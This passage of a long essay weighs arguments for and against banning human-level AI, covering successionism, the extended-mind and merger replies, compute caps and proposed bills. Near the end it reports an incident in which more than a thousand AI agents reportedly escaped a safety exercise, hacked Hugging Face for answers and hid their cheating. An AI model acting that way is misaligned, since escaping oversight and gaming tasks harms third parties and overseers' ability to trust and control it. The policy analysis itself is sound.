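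This objection does not support a permanent ban, because it would no longer hold if most people came to want human-level AI. It also applies to some extent to a ban, since people with diseases that AI might have cured have not agreed to go without the cure, though an elected government could at least claim to be acting for them.

### The case for succession

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to take humanity's place. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a definition from the news site Vox, which describes successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and that holding it back would be wrong, even if humans go extinct. Torres distinguishes them from people who hope to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines.

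Moravec, the roboticist who expected robots to outbid people for land and energy, did not think this would be a tragedy. He called intelligent machines "mind children", heirs to human culture though not to human genes. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 passage in which he predicted that machines "in whom we can take pride" would call themselves our descendants. Hardly anyone considers it a catastrophe that parents die and leave the world to their children. If machines are our children in the sense that matters, the end of humanity would be the same kind of inheritance on a very large scale.

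But children normally inherit after their parents have died of unrelated causes, whereas machines would be taking over from people who were still alive and still using the world. This objection applies to the takeover that Moravec forecast, but not to a slow succession in which machines took over as people freely chose to have fewer children.

Whether people could take a parent's pride in their machines also depends on how the machines turn out. Michael Bess, in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, grants that people might end up as proud parents. But the machines might also be as oblivious to people as people are to the microbes in their intestines, or might mine human bodies for trace elements. He argues that nobody can know which until the machines exist, and by then it would be too late. He also thinks designers can't remove the danger with built-in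 rules, because a truly autonomous machine would be able to get round its rules and would eventually do so. The second claim is doubtful, since people who are able to abandon their deepest values mostly don't want to. But nobody has shown how to give a machine values that stable.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that future people would differ from us even without AI. Our ancestors of a thousand years ago would dislike much of what we value, and our descendants will probably keep changing too. We do not think our ancestors were entitled to prevent us. So people who object to AI only because its values would differ from theirs should also object to their own descendants.

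This is a good reply to anyone who wants present-day values to last forever. It does not show that every difference is acceptable, since we would want to prevent our descendants from becoming torturers if we could. Human values have also changed gradually, with each generation bringing up the next, and some feelings have hardly changed. A Roman parent would recognise our grief at the death of a child, but a machine might not have anything like grief.

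Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, wants a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so valuable in itself that people should gladly let it determine the future of life. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises this view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar, but he now asks who decided that humanity was inferior, and why superiority would entitle anything to take over the cosmos. He points out that people try to preserve many less capable forms of life.

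The duty to step aside is the weakest part of Faggella's view. Even if creating such a being would be wonderful, it might be able to live alongside people. Torres calls this the coexistence view and thinks it is totally implausible, because people would be useless to their superiors and would use up resources. A powerful machine may well reason that way, but then it is hard to see what would make it worthy. A successionist could answer that the same resources would support far more and far happier minds. But that reasoning would also justify replacing some humans with other, happier humans, which almost everyone rejects.

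Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, has compared humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that in August 2014 he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Torres, many people took this to mean that AI should replace humanity, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called it terrifying. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the post as a change from his earlier warning, but adds that he still has concerns about AI safety.

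The post does not mention people dying out. A bootloader stays on the disk after the computer starts but has nothing left to do, which sounds more like the well-kept animal than like extinction. Either way, Musk was describing as a success something he had once hoped would not happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known supporters of a ban on superintelligence, moved in roughly the opposite direction. Arc Magazine reports that in 1998 he declared, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". The Singularity means the moment when technological change becomes too fast for people to follow.

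### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, once argued that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Musk, who disagreed, has said that Page called him a speciesist. The word comes from the debate about animals and describes someone who gives a creature's interests less weight simply because of its species.

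The charge has some force. If a machine could suffer as a person does, its suffering would matter even though it ran on silicon. So "they aren't human" is not a good enough reason to prefer a future with people in it, though there are better reasons.

People have special obligations to those close to them. A mother can save her own child first without thinking that other children are worth less, and someone could favor humanity in the same way. Racists have also appealed to loyalty to their own kind, but they harm people who exist. A ban would stop anyone from creating a certain kind of machine, and a machine that never exists has no interests to harm. This difference from racism would no longer hold if conscious machines already existed and the ban required people to destroy them.

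A second reason is doubt about whether AI is conscious. If AI feels nothing, a galaxy full of it would contain nobody to enjoy it, and succession would fail by its supporters' own standards. Vallor thinks the systems of 2024 were "dark inside". Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so replacing people, who certainly have experiences, with machines that may have none would be an enormous gamble. This is a reason to wait until we understand consciousness better, and it would no longer apply if someone showed that the machines had rich and happy lives.

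The objection from consent would remain even then. European colonists often argued that they would put land to better use than the people living on it. Sometimes they did produce more, but that did not give them a right to take the land. Likewise, people who want to keep living and governing themselves do not have to prove that they are the best possible inhabitants of the Earth.

### How many AI researchers accept succession

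Apparently nobody has surveyed AI researchers on whether they accept succession, but Field (2025) asked about something fairly close in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academic researchers. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, including that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare "that we should care about". 57% agreed with this one, 21% disagreed and 22% were neutral.

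The response rate was about 10%, so these people may not be typical of the field. More importantly, someone can care about the welfare of cows without wanting cows to run the country, and can likewise agree with Field's statement while rejecting succession completely.

Other evidence is even less direct. David A. Price's Wall Street Journal essay calls succession "a niche position in the AI world" with influential believers. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes the researcher Richard Sutton as succession's distinguished advocate. Sutton also considers succession inevitable. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated noticeably when a columnist asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, but eventually said that it should survive.

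Much larger numbers have circulated for support of a different view. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give ultimate control to an all-powerful AI. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is one person's impression, from an essay written three weeks after Teslo moved to San Francisco. Handoverism is also a view about who should be in control, and some may support it because they hope a benevolent AI would keep people alive.

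### What a ban would cost

Kurzweil's case against relinquishment rests largely on disease and poverty. He asked how many people in 2000 would want to return to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives that 99% of humanity had led a couple of centuries earlier. He added that many people still lived precariously, and that this was itself a reason to continue technological progress.

This is a powerful argument against giving up technology in general, but a ban on human-level AI would not return anyone to life in 1800. Other kinds of progress would continue. If incomes grew by 2% a year, they would still double every 35 years. The ban would forgo whatever additional progress human-level AI would bring.

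Kurzweil would probably reply that people cannot remove one technology and leave the rest intact. He agrees with Kaczynski on this point and quotes him as saying that medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, computer science and other fields. A ban would therefore slow some medical research that has no obvious connection with human-level AI. The size of this effect would depend on how narrowly governments defined the ban.

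Whether displacement justifies a ban would also depend on how long the ban lasted, because a temporary ban postpones the benefits while a permanent one loses them. In an open letter that Torres quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander contrasts giving scientists the time they need to make superintelligence safe with banning it forever. Both would stop people from building it now, but he thinks only a permanent ban would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

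We can roughly estimate how long a delay would be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that human-level AI would prevent all these deaths. Suppose also that building it now would carry a 10% risk of killing all 8.3 billion people, and that waiting would remove the risk. Building it now would then kill 830 million people on average, as many as would die in about 14 years of delay, so any shorter delay would save lives on balance.

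The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the AI would prevent only one death in ten, a delay of up to about 140 years would be worthwhile. If the risk were 1% and the AI would prevent every death, the longest worthwhile delay would be about 17 months. The calculation also leaves out future generations. Parfit would include them, which would justify a much longer delay, unless the lives of machines could make up for the loss of theirs.

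A permanent ban is harder to defend this way. The deaths it causes would add up every year, while the risk it avoids would not, so the deaths would eventually outweigh the risk unless the AI could never be made safe. A permanent ban therefore needs another justification. The best candidate is preventing the loss of self-government, because people who had handed over control for good would no longer govern themselves, however carefully they had built the machines.

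A temporary ban can also become permanent by accident. Bess wants to defer autonomous human-level AI until people are "completely certain" that it would do no harm. Nobody is ever completely certain that a new technology will do no harm, so his deferral would probably never end. If a ban is meant only to postpone the benefits, it needs a condition for ending that people could meet.

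## The reply that technology is part of what humans are

Humans have never lived without tools. Some people conclude that the fear of displacement rests on a mistake, because technology is no more a rival to humanity than a hand is to its owner. This is the extension argument, and the limb theorist in *Erewhon* gave an early version of it. It has three premises:

1. Tools become parts of the people who use them.
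2. AI is a tool, however capable it becomes.
3. A part of someone cannot displace that person.

It follows that people grow when AI grows, and nobody is displaced. Two philosophers have defended the first premise as literally true of some tools, though it sounds like a figure of speech.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking can happen partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated shapes as fast as the button does, most people would count its work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work outside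 the skull, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason why the location should matter. Under their rule, known as the parity principle, anything in the world that does a job we would call thinking if it happened in the head is part of the thinking.

Clark and Chalmers apply the same idea to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They conclude that the notebook holds part of his belief and is part of Otto himself. Butler's limb theorist had noticed the same thing 126 years earlier, when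 he wrote of modern man that "his memory goes in his pocket-book".

Using a thing is not enough to make it part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features of the notebook:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

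"The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives four conditions for counting information stored outside the head as part of a person's beliefs: the person uses it regularly, can get to it easily, trusts it automatically, and has consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers think the first three are crucial and are unsure about the fourth. At the time, they expected the internet to fail several of these conditions for most people.

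Many philosophers reject the extended mind thesis. They might say that a climber relies completely on a rope, but the rope is still not part of the climber. The parity principle also treats the location of a process as irrelevant, while the critics think location is what matters. Clark and Chalmers themselves were not equally convinced, and a footnote explains that they listed their names in order of how strongly they believed the thesis. Even if they are right about Otto, the extension argument works only if AI resembles his notebook.

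### From a spade to a company without people

A spade is easy to count as part of a person, at least as an extension of the body, because it moves only when the digger moves it. The notebook is easy to count too, because Clark and Chalmers designed their conditions around it.

If a notebook can be part of a person despite being outside the skull, then being inside the skull is not enough to make a brain implant part of them. An implant that rotates shapes when the player wants them rotated is plausibly part of the player. One that determined what the player wanted, on its manufacturer's instructions, would be more like outside control. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) discusses a milder example, a smart tennis racket that corrects its owner's strokes. The owner feels completely at one with the racket, even though it anticipates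 and alters the strokes in ways the owner does not notice. Feeling that a device is part of you is therefore poor evidence that you are in control.

A chatbot is harder to classify. It is easy to reach, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31% of American adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. But it fails the fourth condition, because the user has usually never seen the answer before. It also fails the third if the user is sensible enough to check its answers. The paper also cites research in which language models rated their own confidence at 80–100% whether or not they were right. It concludes that a well-used chatbot is "consulted, not extended".

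This failure might be temporary. If chatbots became so reliable that checking them was a waste of time, people could accept their answers as automatically as Otto accepts his notebook. But the automatic trust that made the machine part of them would also be how they lost control to it. Joy worried about this drift into dependence. Someone who automatically trusts a mind much better than their own lacks the protection Otto has, which is that he wrote the notebook himself.

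The chatbot also takes steps of its own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that theories of the extended mind assume only one source of purposeful activity, the human. A potter discovers the shape of a pot by working the clay, but the clay has no plans. They write that with generative AI, it is as if the clay had begun to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. They think the result can still be the user's own work if the user adopts the machine's contributions and keeps some sense of authorship, as a speaker does when a colleague supplies the word they were looking for. They call this "midtended" cognition, between intended and extended.

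They also deny that such systems are autonomous agents, because the outputs have the structure of human purposes but the systems have no purposes of their own. Noller, another philosopher, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and wants language models governed as elements of extended human agency. Both may be right about a program that finishes a writer's sentences. But a machine can displace people whether or not it has real purposes, as it would displace a company's managers if it made their decisions.

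Clark remained optimistic. In his 2025 essay *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he argued that humans have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools. He cited evidence that players of the board game Go became more inventive after programs began to beat them. *ChatGPT, extended*, which he wrote with two colleagues the same year, is less reassuring for the extension argument, though it is about machines. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a database of 58 of his publications. They ask whether the database is part of the model in the way that the notebook is part of Otto.

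They decide that it probably isn't. Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas a separate program searched the database and gave the passages to the model. Since that program started and finished every exchange, the model could just as well be part of the program. They call this the agency problem, though all three disagree about how much it matters. They add that the problem is disappearing, because newer "agentic" models decide when to search or call on other software. Such a model, rather than the program, might have the extended mind.

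The same argument can be applied to a team of AI agents that runs a company alone. The agents find customers, set prices, negotiate with suppliers and send the profits to an owner who hasn't looked at the accounts for a year. She takes no actions that she could consult them about, and she can't accept what they report because she doesn't read it. They ask her for a signature when the law requires one. If anyone here has an extended mind, it is the team, with the owner as its notebook. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* calls this arrangement *human-extended machine cognition* and quotes an earlier remark of Clark's that the human organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". The word "currently" makes his view compatible with a future in which the organism is neither the core nor the most active element.

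No model in Epoch AI's test met its standard for an employee, so a company like this is still mostly hypothetical. But human-level AI could run one by definition, and the second premise fails in that case because it uses "tool" in two senses. A tool can be something that a person owns and that obeys them, or something so involved in what the person does that its actions are theirs. The agents might always remain tools in the first sense, but the argument depends on the second, which requires the person to start the activity, direct it and use the result. Aristotle mixed the same two senses when he called a slave a living tool and a separate part of the master's body, since owning a person did not make him part of the owner's body.

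### Merger as a forecast and a plan

Some people accept that AI will outgrow its users and hope to join it. This hope is separate from the extension argument because it depends on people doing something they might fail at.

An early version is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He had timed his own work and found that he spent about 85% of his thinking time on preparations such as finding information and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this while people set the goals and judged the results. He distinguished this partnership from one in which a machine merely extends a person's arm or eye. He also distinguished it from systems in which people do only the jobs that nobody has managed to automate, and suggested calling those "humanly extended machines". He thought machines would eventually outdo the brain at most things, and that the partnership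 would last only until then, perhaps for 10 years or 500.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as Fortune (2026) recounts, Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. For about 16 years in between, people would live alongside machines that were at least their equals and improving quickly. If he is right about both dates, the merger will come too late to prevent displacement unless something slows AI down in the meantime.

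In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people should want to be on one team with the machines. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he expected people to be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away. He therefore accepted the first premise of the case for a ban, that AI would displace people who stayed as they are. He also thought the process "probably cannot be stopped", although he wanted worldwide coordination.

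It isn't clear what Altman meant by merging. He wrote that people could put electrodes in their brains or "just become really close friends with a chatbot". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that friendship with a chatbot is not a merger, and that merging two species would take something far more radical. Altman also thought the merger had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and search engines decide what they think. But a limb doesn't tell its owner what to do, so his examples are better evidence that people are losing control than that they are growing.

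He has continued to describe the future both ways. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", TechRadar reported. In January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, his start-up for connecting brains to computers, according to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a sceptical blog post. Yet The Nation (2026) notes that on 1 May he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them". If OpenAI could be sure of building only tools, people would have much less need to merge with AI.

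### Whether anyone would survive the merger

Joy asked how likely it is that people who download themselves into their technology will "thereafter be ourselves or even human". These are two questions, since someone might survive as the same person without remaining human, an outcome Hillis would presumably have been happy with.

In the simplest kind of download, a machine scans a brain and runs a copy of it. If the scan does no damage, the original person is still alive afterwards, so the copy must be somebody else, even if it shares their memories. Destroying the brain during the scan would leave only the copy, but it is hard to see how killing the original person could turn the copy into them. Parfit thought this matters less than it seems, because we should care about whether someone carries on our memories and intentions, even if that someone is not strictly us. Anyone planning to be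 scanned would need to be very confident that he was right.

Gradual replacement avoids leaving the original person alive alongside a copy. Suppose surgeons replace one of your 86 billion neurons with a chip that responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. You notice nothing, so they replace another. Eventually you have no neurons left, but you never seemed to stop existing. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described an operation like this, in which a robot surgeon replaces the brain layer by layer while the patient stays awake and can reverse each step.

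Chalmers argued in 1995 that consciousness would survive the replacement of neurons with chips. Otherwise it would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced, or fade while the patient sincerely reported that nothing had changed, and he found both implausible. Searle, who had argued with Kurzweil in front of Joy, took the second possibility more seriously. He imagined a patient who is going blind and hears his own voice, which he no longer controls, telling the doctors that he can see. No behavioural test could show whether consciousness had survived or faded, because the chips would produce the same behaviour either way.

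Even if Chalmers is right, his argument gives little support to the idea that people could keep up with AI by merging with it. The argument depends on every chip doing exactly what the old neuron did, so that the patient thinks just as before. Surgeons could then run the chips faster, but a person who thought a thousand times faster would still have human memory and blind spots. Matching a superintelligence would require changing how the patient thinks, and the argument would no longer apply because the chips would no longer do what the neurons did.

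Hillis was probably right that people would get used to gradual changes. But gradual changes can add up to the loss of a person, as they do in Alzheimer's disease, even when each day is much like the one before. Whether someone survives a series of changes depends on what remains at the end.

### The speed of brains and machines

Merging without replacing the brain requires a fast connection to it, and the brain may be too slow to use one. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, collects measurements of human performance. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), so the typist manages about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar figures for tasks as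 different as playing video games and memorising packs of cards, although the senses take in around a billion bits a second. Some neuroscientists think that 10 is too low because it leaves out the unconscious work of controlling the body, as in walking, but that work wouldn't help someone follow a machine's reasoning.

Brain implants have so far helped people who have lost speech or movement, and the speeds they reach are in the same range. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that an implant let a paralysed woman produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak, with about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later an implant at the University of California, Davis, got more than 97% of a man's words right at around 32 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. The first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink moved a cursor at 8 bits a second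 in 2024, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. By January 2026 Neuralink had enrolled 21 people in its trials.

These results are wonderful for the patients, and better electrodes should improve them. But if the limit lies in the brain, even a perfect connection would let a healthy person communicate only about as fast as they already can, which is why Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead.

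The machines have no such limit. Suppose an AI agent writes 75 words a second, a plausible speed for a language model. A person reads about four words a second, so the agent writes roughly 19 times as fast as its human partner can read. Reading one hour's output from a thousand agents would take one person more than six years at eight hours a day. The person could read summaries instead, but then the agents would decide what was important enough to include.

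A person working with a machine may also do worse than the machine alone. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and conclude from such work that simply combining people with AI often produces worse results than the stronger partner working alone. Most of these experiments used simpler systems than today's, and the results varied enormously, so the finding may not apply to careful combinations. But it suggests that people who merged with machines would not automatically win Moravec's competition for resources, since a company that waited for its humans would lose to one that didn't.

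A person who merged with a machine might still feel that they had grown, even if their brain contributed 10 bits a second and the machine contributed nearly everything else. The smart racket example shows why that feeling would be unreliable. If removing the human part made no difference to what the merged being did, it would be hard to say that humans had not been displaced.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* nevertheless argues for merging people with machines faster, because its author doubts that people can otherwise keep control of the world and thinks limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance. That is a reason to fund research on implants and also to want more time, since AI is much closer to human level than implants are to merging anyone with it.

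### Who is extended

So far the argument has treated humanity as one user with one set of tools, but an extension always extends particular people. When a firm replaces its accountants with AI, the AI may well be an extension of the owners, but the accountants have still lost their jobs. The third premise is true, since a part of someone cannot displace that person, but that part can still displace other people.

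Butler's limb theorist, who thought only millionaires had all their limbs, also wrote that people vary their physique "with advancing or decreasing wealth". People can lose the use of machines when they can't pay the electricity bill, but they don't normally lose parts of their bodies when they become poorer.

Most users don't own their AI. The company that does can change a chatbot overnight, raise its price or train it to favour a sponsor. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe information that somebody else had slipped into his notebook, and left the question open. A company that supplies a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people could do the equivalent to all of them at once, and users who had absorbed the chatbot more completely into their thinking would be less likely to notice.

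People might also find AI hard to give up. The theorist who regarded machines as limbs feared that they would make the human body "purely rudimentary", and there is some evidence that AI can weaken skills in a similar way. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. Critics answer that the two groups of patients differed and that other measures did not fall significantly. Reviews covering more than a hundred classroom studies found that calculators generally improved pupils' skills, so a loss of skill from AI is far from certain. Generative AI could be worse than calculators because it can compose arguments as well as do arithmetic for people, but nobody has yet established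 that it is.

If everyone had an equally good AI that only they controlled, much of this objection would disappear, because people would still compete but on roughly equal terms. The extension argument therefore depends on a political arrangement that gives everyone such an AI. It doesn't mention this arrangement, which would be hard to secure if, as Drago and Laine fear, governments stopped needing their people.

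### What the reply would prove about a ban

If the argument succeeded anyway, AI would be part of everyone who used it. Clark and Chalmers point out that interfering with someone's environment could then be as serious as interfering with their person. Taking Otto's notebook would be more like assault than theft. Confiscating an AI that someone had relied on for years might be similar, which would be a strong objection to banning systems already in use.

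This reply would be a much weaker objection to a ban on systems that nobody has built than to a ban on technology people already use, because stopping someone from growing a third arm is different from cutting one off. People might have a right to extend themselves, but that right would have limits, since the law already restricts what people may do with the arms they have. A private nuclear weapon would also extend its owner's reach, but few people think anyone has a right to own one.

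Even if the argument succeeds, other reasons for a ban remain. An AI that counts as part of its users could still kill everyone by accident. The argument also defends AI only while people start, direct and use its work, so a government could accept it and still forbid a team of AI agents that runs a company alone.

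## What exactly would be forbidden

A government that wanted to stop teams of AI agents from running companies on their own would need a law that a court could apply. The law would have to specify what kind of AI nobody may build, the threshold at which a system counts as that kind, and how long the ban lasts. Existing proposals disagree about all three.

### Five proposals

Joy's relinquishment is the oldest of the proposals. It is also the broadest, because it covers some research as well as machines. Joy gave no threshold and no end date.

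Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) targets systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre would make the developers of such a system liable for any harm it did, even if they had been careful, and he hopes this would deter them from building it. He would also limit compute to rule out superintelligence.

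In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until certain conditions are met. More than 71,000 people, including Prince Harry, have signed it.

A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky cofounded, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop both large training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) and research into better methods.

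The fifth proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new government department had written rules for it, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison.

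| Proposal | Object | Threshold | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's relinquishment | Dangerous technologies and some of the knowledge behind them | None | No end given |
| Aguirre | Superintelligence, and human-level AI that is also autonomous | 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ a second | Until people understand AI well enough to decide together |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | None | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
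| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence, large training runs and research that leads towards it | 10²⁴ operations in training | Until researchers can reliably make AI safe, possibly for decades |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI | Better than humans in most domains; for the pause, 10²⁵ operations in training | Permanent; the pause lasts until the new department has staff and rules |

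An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025.

Sanders and Casar's bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Three milder bills are also before Congress, and each would set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None is a ban, although a regulator that rejected every model would have the same effect. In Britain, a member of parliament has introduced a bill against superintelligence, but bills of its type very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

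### Why "human-level" is a poor legal line

Aguirre avoids the term "human-level" because it doesn't specify which humans or which of their abilities. The usual answer is a skilled person doing essentially any cognitive work. That is precise enough for a debate, but a court would need to know how skilled the person must be and how many kinds of work count.

The reach of Sanders and Casar's bill depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they later introduced requires the system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That seems to permit AI that only equals people. But an AI that does accounts as well as a skilled accountant does them better than nearly everyone, because most people can't do accounts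 at all. If the law compares AI with an average person, it still bans human-level AI, and it may already ban some of the models that companies sell. Someone facing 20 years in prison would ask the court to strike the law down as too vague, which American courts can do when people can't tell what a criminal law forbids.

AI's abilities are also very uneven. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis but has not yet met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A judge would learn very little from a single level that averaged such different results.

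AI also won't become human-level on a particular day, because it passes people at one task after another. If the ban covers only AI that can do essentially everything, it won't apply until AI acquires the last ability, and by then the system will be far better than people at most of the others. A company could also stay within the law by leaving its model bad at something unimportant.

A legislature could instead list abilities it considers dangerous. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons. These are easier to test for than a general level of intelligence, but some AI may already have them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes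 an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. If that counts as being able to deceive people, this part of the bill could forbid existing agents.

Another drawback of any test of ability is that somebody has to build the system before anyone can test it. Aguirre warns that a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that someone may leak or steal it. A ban therefore works better if officials can measure something before the system is built. Compute is the obvious choice, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of expensive chips that only a few companies can make.

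### A compute cap that wears out

Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. The proposed thresholds range from 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty to 10²⁷ in Aguirre's plan. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require tests of advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill-summary site CongressDocket.

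Whatever number a government picks, it will mean less every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold a year. Suppose that human-level AI would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, and that governments forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁴. The compute needed would then fall as follows:

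- Today it is 1,000 times the cap.
- After two years it is about 110 times the cap.
- After four years it is about 12 times the cap.
- After six years it is 1.4 times the cap.
- About four months later it drops below the cap, and anyone with enough chips can build human-level AI legally.

In general, the cap lasts for log(G) / log(r) years, where G is the gap at the start (here 1,000) and r is the yearly gain in efficiency (here 3). The gap is invented, and the rate is uncertain too. Aguirre cites 2.5-fold a year for image recognition, which would make the cap last seven and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would shorten the six years to about four and a half.

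Governments could respond by lowering the cap threefold every year, to about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations after six years. The draft treaty lets people own up to 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, without monitoring. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at half their top speed they could reach the lower cap in two days. To enforce that cap, inspectors would have to watch small businesses and eventually people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

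They propose banning research that makes AI more efficient. If that reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cap in the example would last 17 years. They started with restrictions on machines, but concluded that nobody could control the machines for long without also controlling what people learn about building them. This brings them close to Joy, who wanted to restrict knowledge from the beginning. They don't like this conclusion and admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope the ban can be narrow, since they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

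A cap on training compute also doesn't limit how much compute a model uses to answer, and many newer models give better answers when they use more. So Aguirre would limit how fast a system may run as well, to roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. He concedes that a compute limit is crude. He thinks it probably wouldn't stop human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it were quite low, which is why he relies on liability too.

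### Kurzweil's objections and the case for keeping tools

Two of Kurzweil's objections to Joy's plan also apply to these proposals. He argued that a technology's benefits and dangers are entangled, and that relinquishment could work only if it was "fine-grained", meaning that people gave up specific dangerous designs but not the whole field.

His example of a fine-grained rule was a ban on machines that carry the instructions for copying themselves. Under a design by Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture, each machine would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server. If anything went wrong, the operators could presumably stop the copying by shutting down the server. Nanotechnology could otherwise continue, and people would lose very little.

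A cap on the largest training runs is closer to this rule than to giving up a field. A small number of companies build the most advanced AI, whereas nanotechnology has many separate projects, and Aguirre notes that a single firm, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips for AI. He also suggests something like the broadcast architecture for AI, with chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence.

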